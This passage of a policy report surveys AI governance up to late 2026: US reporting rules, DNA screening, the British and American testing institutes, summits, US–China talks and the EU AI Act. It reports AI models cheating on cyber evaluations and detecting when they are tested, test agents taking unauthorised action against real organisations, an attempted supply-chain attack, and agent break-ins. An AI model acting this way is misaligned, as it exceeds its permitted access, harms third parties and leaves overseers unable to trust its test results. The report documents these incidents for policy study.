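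The best reply is that the order relied on one of the Defense Production Act's milder powers, gathering information about an industry. BIS had long used that power to survey manufacturers, and it placed the proposed rule among its regulations on such surveys. The act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, a purpose the order cites. These are good arguments for asking who owns large computing clusters, but they are less convincing for an indefinite duty to hand over safety test results, which looks more like product regulation than a survey. No court settled whether the act authorised the reporting duties before the order was repealed.

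Critics also objected to the burden of reporting. BIS expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies", though violations could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. For a company spending $140 million on a training run, a quarterly report is a minor cost. The objection was stronger for small laboratories that could fall under the order's biological threshold, and it would have applied to more companies if computing became cheaper and Commerce left the general threshold unchanged.

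### Foreign customers of American clouds

Biden also wanted to know when foreigners trained large models on rented American chips, so he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of these cloud services would have to check each customer's identity and keep records of the customer's address, payments and internet connections.

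Commerce published the proposal on 29 January 2024. According to *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024), the proposal would also have let the department block or restrict cloud business with particular foreigners or whole jurisdictions that had abused American services for cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that other industries already run similar customer checks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned of heavy compliance costs and a definition broad enough to include all sufficiently large models, even those unrelated to hacking.

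Commerce did not finish this rule under Biden either. Crowell's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that part of it had a separate legal basis in an order Trump signed in January 2021. The 2025 repeal therefore did not rule it out entirely. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips does not replace it, because that rule excludes data centres in the United States.

### What survived the repeal

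Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan, published that July, did not restore the reporting duty, but it kept government testing of frontier models for national security risks and supported screening orders for synthetic DNA. A June 2026 order on frontier models took up some of the same tasks as Biden's but relied on voluntary cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

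DNA screening addresses a later step in making a biological weapon. A model might explain how to build a virus, but the user still needs the genetic material, which specialised companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends them. A supplier that recognises part of a dangerous pathogen's DNA in an order can refuse it, whichever model the customer used, including one with published weights.

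The government had issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. Biden's order made screening a condition of federal research funding (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026), and the White House published the detailed framework in April 2024. The framework survived the repeal of Biden's order, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a June letter that more than 400 days had passed without a clear result.

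The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and use software that NIST has checked to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that the software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years for a violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

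This is stricter than Biden's framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but it has large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get the money it needs for the work. All three comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

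The largest gap is that buyers without federal funding can still use a supplier that does no screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require all suppliers to screen (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). A bill by the Republican senator Tom Cotton would do this through the Commerce Department, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has its own bill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

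## Government testing institutes, safety summits and the US–China dialogue

Biden's order made companies report the results of their own tests. Britain had already decided to have a government institute test the models, and the United States soon set up a similar one. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or block its release. Governments also began holding summits on AI safety in 2023. By 2026 the summits were mostly about economic development, and the United States and China were discussing the dangers of AI directly.

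### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay in the Financial Times warning about a race to build "God-like AI". That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first such body with public backing, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

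In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Startups Magazine reports that he also gave it a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Thian describes the change as a move away from reliable and ethical AI towards security and crime. That is only partly true of the institute's later work, which still covers loss of control, including whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they can copy themselves.

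The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access. The institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but Politico found two months later that most leading developers were not yet allowing this. Access has improved since then. The AI Security Institute lists continuing collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a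 partnership with Microsoft from May 2026.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In government, it has not given the institute any legal power over these companies. The advantage of the voluntary arrangement is that companies can show the testers unreleased models and discuss weaknesses without handing evidence to a regulator. However, a company that expects bad results can refuse testing.

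### The American institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, and put it inside NIST. Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain was spending. NIST writes standards and has no regulatory powers, and Biden's order did not require companies to let the institute test their AI systems.

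In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It had already agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly. The two institutes published their first joint reports that autumn, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release but published the results afterwards, so customers could not use the results to judge beforehand whether the models should be released.

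The institute survived the repeal of Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that national security had too often been a pretext for regulation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess Chinese models, and to resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. That last task may make it awkward for the institute to publish bad news about American models, and the model it tested jointly with the British institute, Kimi K3, was Chinese. It still tests American models by agreement, and the June 2026 executive order on frontier models kept testing before release voluntary.

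### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The British institute's best-known test of 2026 is "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that it also used on Kimi K3. The model starts with access to the network and has to do reconnaissance, then move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

Older tests measured one skill at a time, usually by asking a model to find a hidden piece of text in a vulnerable system. A model could be good at each skill and still fail at a long operation, so the institute wanted a test that combined the skills.

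Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish at the end of April, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised GPT-5.5's count to 3 and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

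Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten are consistent with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore have done better on this test by chance. But it also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before.

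The simulated company was also an easy target, because nobody was defending its network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once inside their networks, but the institute could not say how the model would do against good defences. The finding is still serious, because many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

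The institute tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months on its narrower cyber tasks, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. The time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ doubling time) in a year:

- 8 months: 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times a year
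- 4.7 months: 2^2.55, or about 5.9 times a year

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. The institute can no longer tell how far beyond those tasks such models could go, and it is building harder tests with active defenders.

### What the results changed

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public. The institute had tested the model before deployment, so Anthropic may have known the results when it made that decision, but Anthropic's own tests had also shown what the model could do. OpenAI did release a similar model, GPT-5.5. Willison (2026), a software developer, and Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, both pointed out that it was generally available.

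One release was therefore restricted and another was open after the same test. Safeguards may justify some of the difference, since a public model can refuse harmful requests that testers can make. But the British government had no rule for how many successful attacks were too many, and no power to enforce one. The results have been more useful to defenders. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting themselves against such attacks and on using AI to find their own weaknesses.

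Testing has also caused harm. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through third-party software they install. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret because a model may pass a test without the skill it was meant to measure.

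These incidents are a good reason to keep skilled testers in government, because the testers found behaviour that matters for loss of control. The incidents also weaken the assumption that officials can study a dangerous model safely by keeping it in a laboratory.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their concerns included cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control over AI. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

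The aims changed quickly over the next three summits:

| Summit | Main subject | Governments that signed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | severe risks from frontier models | 28 and the EU, including the US and China | to work with governments on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 and the EU in the ministers' statement, without China | to publish safety frameworks |
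| Paris, February 2025 | investment and the public interest | about 60, including China but not the US or Britain | no comparable new safety promise |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | access and economic development | more than 80, including the US, Britain and China | to share data on AI use and test models in more languages |

In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. Britain refused to sign the statement for a different reason, saying it was vague about global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. In New Delhi the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether.

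The wider agenda had a reasonable basis, since most countries at the New Delhi summit have no frontier developer, and many worry more about being left without AI than about a laboratory in California losing control of it. But the number of signatories rose as the commitments on catastrophic risk became weaker, so it is a poor measure of progress on that problem.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

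The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Before the Paris summit, each was to publish a framework explaining how it assessed severe risks and the point at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

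METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025, the month after the Paris summit. The 12 included most of the leading American developers, although xAI had published only a draft. Zhipu and the French company Mistral were among those missing. The companies that mattered most had therefore largely kept their promise to publish, and probably sooner than they would have without a public deadline.

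The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them, and no government can punish a company that changes its mind. A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much discretion this leaves companies. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it had honoured them, but told Time magazine that it had given the model to the British institute only after release.

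In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they aimed to propose common thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit. These would have given the companies' frameworks an outside standard, but no common thresholds followed in Paris. Governments did keep a promise to connect their testing institutes. Ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network, which met in Seoul in July 2026, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and no longer has "safety" in its name.

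### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park also asked for a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chairs it, and the British institute has coordinated the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About a hundred experts write each full edition, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts summarise the evidence and note where researchers disagree, but do not recommend policies.

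The 2026 edition warned that pre-release tests had become less reliable, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The report gives countries without their own institute the same evidence Britain has. It has had less influence on the countries that matter most for frontier development. Time reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had supported the first.

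### China's own rules

China can stop a company from offering a model to the public, a power that neither Britain nor the United States had given its testing institute. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures cover only systems offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a model still in the laboratory.

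The assessment mostly covers political and social content. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with threats to the state and to socialist values. A company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Under the standard, developers should also watch for systems that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for uses such as making biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers.

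Chinese officials have since written more directly about catastrophic risk. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the use of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework, which is not binding, recommends ways for people to intervene in or shut down dangerous systems. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but sets no specific duties for developers.

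Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In early 2025 China also set up an association of universities and laboratories as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. These steps weaken the argument, made by some American opponents of regulation, that Beijing does not take the dangers seriously. But there is little evidence so far that the steps restrain Chinese developers. Kimi K3's safeguards, for example, did not stop it from attempting the network attack.

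### The statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

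The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed such a commitment in 2021. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to it, because neither was known to want a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The commitment doesn't cover systems that warn of an attack and suggest a response. A president with ten minutes to decide could keep formal control and still depend entirely on information from an AI system. Neither government offered a way to verify the promise, and software that gives advice would be extremely hard to inspect.

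### An incident channel without defined incidents

Formal contact resumed under President Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Teams from both countries discussed AI again just before Xi visited Washington that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

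The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". The two governments were to hold another exchange by November, according to the official fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed the channel, and the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

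A channel like this could prevent a dangerous mistake. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had reached a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American state attack. A quick explanation from Washington could have calmed them.

For that, the two governments would need to agree on when to call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Both sides would also need to answer calls. China declined a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart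 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a broader purpose for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods may be the most practical part of the plan, because both countries already test models and could compare methods without revealing how their models were built. Sharing tests of hacking or weapons knowledge is risky, however, because a good test can show a rival which abilities to develop.

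### The military understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. That aim is more general, and Xinhua presented it as Xi's own remark to Trump.

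Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would apply to a drone that picks its own target, while the second would allow such a drone as long as a commander had ordered the operation. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot.

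The broad version would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plans. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The narrow version is therefore more believable, though neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

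Even the narrow version would be worth writing down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has settled beforehand which decisions people must make. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two governments could develop such scenarios together without giving up any weapons.

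Trump said after the trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Before the Shenzhen meeting, officials expected the two leaders to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

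## The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI

Unlike the testing institutes in London and Washington, the European Commission, the EU's executive, does not depend on companies' cooperation. It can demand documents from a developer, test its model, fine the company and order the model off the European market. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and had not fined anyone under them by early December.

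### How models came into a law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. The proposal would have banned a few practices and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. This approach was poorly suited to general-purpose models, because the same model can screen job applicants, write poems and explain how viruses spread.

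National governments were already discussing general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT's success made those discussions urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. By October, negotiators for the Parliament and the governments were moving towards an agreement with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

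France, Germany and Italy then objected in a joint paper that November, calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalty for breaking the code. The three governments argued that the risk comes from how people apply AI rather than from the technology. They also had companies to protect, since the French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were both lobbying against rules for models. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting, and for some weeks the whole law seemed at risk of failing.

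The three governments' argument works for a biased hiring tool, because the employer chooses how to use it, but it works badly for catastrophic risk. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model has no practical way to find out whether the model would help make a pathogen, and could not retrain it if it did.

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023 that put binding duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier duties on developers of the most powerful ones. The deal kept part of the three governments' idea by letting developers follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The act entered into force in August 2024.

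### The test for systemic risk

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Developers of all such models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The duties on catastrophic risk apply only to models with "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk of serious harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely and that comes from "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can enter the category in two ways:

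- **By its capabilities.** The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also judge capabilities by benchmarks and other technical tests.
- **By designation.** The Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

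The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would reach it in about 12 days, at a cost of about $14 million. It probably covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek's R1, which the Commission would have to designate for the same rules to apply.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it, according to the text of the act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The notice may therefore be due before training ends.

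The developer can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. This should become easier over time for models just above the threshold, because the law compares them with the most advanced models, which keep improving. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2028, even if newer models are more capable. The Commission would do better to judge such a challenge by what the model can do than by how it compares with other models.

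A compute threshold misses some dangerous models, as the American one did, but the Commission must update the threshold when technology makes it outdated. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25.

### Four duties and a code

The act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
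- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

These duties also apply to developers who publish their models' weights. The act gives little detail on how to carry them out, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, led the safety and security chapter. The code appeared on 10 July 2025.

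### From naming the risks to setting limits

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- large and sophisticated cyberattacks
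- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

Companies must also look for other risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or privacy. The Code's list of risks does not name war between states, but it covers both misuse and loss of control, which makes the Code much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than the American chip controls are.

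The company first writes a safety and security framework, a document that explains how it will manage these risks. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the notice to the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. The company must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. Many companies can reuse existing work for the framework, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the Code and a similar Californian law.

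Before release, the company writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. The testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a criminal would. Samwald and colleagues suggest 20 business days is enough for most of these tests.

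The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. This is the Code's most important rule, although the company decides for itself what is acceptable.

The rule on theft is more modest. It requires companies to protect unreleased model weights from insiders, including the model itself, and from an outside group of about ten skilled professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Companies must also protect against any other attackers they expect, but the Code does not name foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more. A model that is less capable than one with published weights is exempt, because a thief could download the better one.

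### The model report and outside testers

The company records all this in a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also give the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Finally, it must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company must update the report after a serious incident or near miss that undermines the report's reasoning, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

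The report is due by the day the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can have another 15 business days as long as it sends a shorter version at once. Google took about that long, three weeks, to publish its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

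Outsiders who are not financially dependent on the company or under its control must also test the model before release. A company can skip this test if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. That exception is understandable because few people can do this work, but a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard.

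After release, the company must give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It may not punish them for their findings, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
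| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

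### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

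A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the duties in the act and show that it does so by other means. Signing makes this simpler, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to give businesses more time to comply with other parts. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out the new dates, and SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* covers models that were already on the market when the duties began.

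| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers over developers of newer general-purpose models; labels for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| August 2027 | Enforcement for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
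| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The amendments did not change the systemic-risk test or the start date for enforcement. The rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, will therefore apply 16 months after the Commission began enforcing the general-purpose AI rules, which were not in that proposal.

### The first months of enforcement

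The Commission can fine a company that breaches the rules for general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also interview staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It was adding 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

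The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty companies received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission enclosed guidance on how outsiders should test a model.

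OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the main test of the new powers, after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and whether any had happened in Europe.

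Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a weakness in the reporting rule, because the five-day deadline for a cyber breach does not start until the company notices the breach.

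The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information.

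### Whether the act covers a test that goes wrong

The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the summer's incidents fall outside the act because they happened during tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

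The Commission has a reasonable case, because the duty to assess systemic risks covers those that arise from developing a model, and this would mean little if everything before release were exempt. In the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a court may read the exemption literally. The exemption helps a company less if its model was already on sale, so much may depend on the answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved.

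If the exemption covers a model that escapes during development, the Commission could act on loss of control at any company only after that company had decided to sell the model.

### The competitiveness objection

In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the act for two years. They argued that complicated and overlapping rules would put Europe further behind in AI. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses.

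The objection is stronger for those rules than for the systemic-risk duties, because the rules affect thousands of ordinary companies that use AI to hire staff or run machinery. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. Most were American. The main costs of the systemic-risk duties are for tests and paperwork that the leading developers already do in some form. The Code also lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports.

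The number of companies affected could grow, though. Many European start-ups can afford a $14 million training run, and the price will fall. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25, it will eventually be reading reports on models that pose little danger, and small developers will be paying to produce them. The Commission would make better use of the AI Office's time by raising the threshold and designating the occasional dangerous model below it.

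President Trump complains that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies. The systemic-risk duties do fall mainly on American companies, but the threshold for them is the same for companies of any nationality.

### The objection that the Code is too weak

Other critics say the Code relies too much on companies' own word. A developer sets its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, and it can release a model without the AI Office's approval. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories also want the Commission to be ready to escalate from asking questions to running its own tests, issuing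 fines and removing models from the market. They argue this would help European companies.
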